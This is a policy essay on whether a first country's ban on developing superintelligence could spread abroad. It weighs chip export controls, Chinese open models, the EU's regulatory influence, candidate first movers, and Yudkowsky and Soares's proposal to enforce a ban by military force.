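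Even so, Huawei makes enough chips to train large models. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output could reach the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill in about 33 days. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so training might take two or three times as long. The controls make it harder for China to match the leading companies' much larger training runs, but they could not stop a determined Chinese government from exceeding that threshold.

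A threat to withhold chips also works only if the target government wants them. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies. China then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, leaving about 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipments but did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

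China is building its own industry partly because of the controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter on AI policy, cites an earlier case as a warning. After the United States restricted exports of satellite technology in the 1990s, the US share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent within a decade, while China developed its own capability faster.

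The controls did help spread one policy. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines after months of American lobbying. Both governments had security concerns of their own, so American pressure may not have been their only reason. They also gave up only some sales to one country, a much smaller sacrifice than closing a domestic industry. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American senators have proposed compelling both countries to match US restrictions.

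### Whether the threat would be credible

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set worldwide conditions on access to chips by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different licensing requirements. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Allies that resisted licensing rules would probably put up much stronger resistance to a demand that they ban frontier AI.

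The same November rule tightened controls elsewhere. Exporters now need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. They also need one for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a high risk of diversion to China. Days later, the treasury secretary said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

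American policy has changed direction several times in two years. A government told to ban frontier AI or lose access to chips might reasonably stall until the next change. It would have less reason to stall if several supplier countries had made the same demand in a treaty.

American pressure can also work against strict laws. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that his administration's AI plan recommended limiting AI funding for US states with burdensome AI laws. The United States could also punish a country that banned frontier AI first.

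A different proposal relies more on reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could buy advanced chips if they gave verifiable assurances. Only five supplier countries would need to participate actively. China would have a way to regain access, which the current controls don't offer. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a country could join any such agreement, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

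### Chinese models as a substitute

Countries that lose access to American AI may not need chips for frontier training, because they can download a Chinese model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government later reversed the order.

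Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that other countries learned from the episode not to depend on American AI. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think also build on Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to different models, Chinese open models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

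The timing proves less than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. Training a large model takes longer than a day, so the order can only have influenced how these developers presented their work. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because people who use a service for switching between models tend to care about price, and Chinese models are cheap. The national models are better evidence, since governments chose Chinese technology for projects meant to last.

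Open models weaken any threat to cut a country off, because they are a free substitute only months behind the best public models. But they also make a ban easier to accept, since a country that can adapt somebody else's model gives up less by agreeing not to train its own. That would help a ban only if China, which supplies most of the best open models, eventually joined it.

### The Brussels effect

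A large market offers another kind of leverage, often called the Brussels effect because the EU is the usual example. It takes two forms. In the first, companies follow EU rules everywhere because maintaining a separate product for Europe would cost more. In the second, foreign governments pass similar laws, either to keep trade simple or because they think the EU's law is a good model. The second form is policy diffusion, though it may involve imitation or competition as well as pressure.

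The EU's influence on AI law is clearer in Brazil. In December 2024 its Senate approved a bill that, like the EU's AI Act, sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and puts duties on high-risk systems. The banned uses include social scoring by public authorities. Brazil had already modelled its 2018 data protection law on the EU's. The AI bill still had to pass the lower house before it could become law.

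South Korea borrowed more selectively from the EU's AI Act. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also places extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and lending. But it has no list of banned uses, which is the part of the EU law most relevant to whether a ban would spread. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, while the EU's fines for banned uses go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

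American states have also passed laws that resemble European rules. CSIS compared state bills with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and found that both require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The EU may have influenced the states, but both sets of rules could have drawn on what companies were already doing, since leading AI companies had promised similar measures at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS also found that modest bills close to industry practice became law, while the strictest failed. A ban would depart further from industry practice than any of these bills.

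The EU has meanwhile softened its own approach to AI regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It also withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Governments thinking of copying the Act could see that its designers considered parts of it too hard to apply on schedule.

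### Why a ban on building travels less well

Rules on products have effects abroad because they apply wherever the product is sold. A Californian company that wants European customers must meet the EU's rules on its models, even if it trained them elsewhere. Companies usually train one model for the whole world, so a European rule about how to test or document that model can change what customers in Japan receive.

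A law against developing superintelligence in Europe would not apply to a company that trains its models in Texas. The EU could extend the law's reach by closing its market to any company that develops superintelligence anywhere. Similarly, since 2013 it has banned the sale of new cosmetics that rely on animal tests, even if the tests took place abroad.

A shampoo maker could comply by using other safety tests and still sell shampoo. An AI company would have to stop its most advanced work worldwide to keep its European customers. If it expected enormous profits from superintelligence, it would probably leave Europe instead, as OpenAI briefly left Italy. European officials would also struggle to enforce the rule, because examining a chatbot sold in Paris would not tell them whether its developer was secretly training something more dangerous elsewhere.

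### Three possible first movers

The mechanisms that a first ban could set off depend heavily on which country adopts it.

| First country to ban | What it could withhold | Mechanisms it could set off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips, design software, cloud computing, its market | Coercion, competition, learning, imitation | China can continue with its own chips |
| Britain | A mid-sized market | Imitation, learning | Developers can move abroad |
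| Small state with no frontier developer | Almost nothing | Imitation | The ban costs it nothing, so it persuades few others |

An American ban would have by far the largest effect. The government could refuse to export chips to countries without similar laws, and most importers would have no adequate substitute for several years. The ban could also convince other governments that the United States took the danger seriously, since it would be giving up its most valuable industry. Chinese leaders might feel safer slowing down once they no longer feared losing a race, or they might see a chance to take America's customers.

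Britain has no comparable means of pressure. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American owner could move the work. Britain's best asset is probably its AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models. If the institute published convincing evidence of danger, other governments could learn from it whether or not Britain passed a ban. A British ban might encourage similar countries, such as Canada, to pass their own and form a coalition, but Britain would depend on their willingness to imitate it.

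The Netherlands is a middle power with more leverage, because no other country sells EUV machines. In principle it could block their sale to factories that supply frontier developers. But ASML makes the light source for those machines in San Diego, so an American government that opposed the Dutch policy could cut off an essential part.

A small state such as Barbados could pass a ban immediately and argue for one at the UN. Belgium's landmine ban showed that a small country can start a movement, but Belgium had an army that could have used the weapon it gave up. A country that could never build frontier AI gives up nothing by banning it, so other countries would have no sacrifice to match. Its ban would matter most if it kept out a developer looking to relocate.

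### The use of force

Some supporters of a ban would go beyond trade restrictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss holdout states in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Miotti and Browne, they expect leaders who understood the danger to stop for their own sake. If a state were still determined to press ahead, they think the signatories might have to use military force.

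They want signatories to announce this policy clearly in advance, so that no government miscalculates and force is rarely needed. They accept that a limited strike could lead to war if the other state escalated, and consider that risk justified to save humanity. They cite the American attack on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

The main objection to bombing data centres is that the two countries best able to build superintelligence, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. A strike on either could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. A strike on a weaker country would be less dangerous, but a weaker country would also be easier to stop by withholding chips. The attackers might also be wrong about the target, as the United States and its allies were in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction it did not have.

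Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while they expect superintelligence to leave none. That argument works only for a government that is nearly certain of the danger. A government that thought superintelligence had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a strike had a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, would have good reason not to attack. The Iranian precedent doesn't help much either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.
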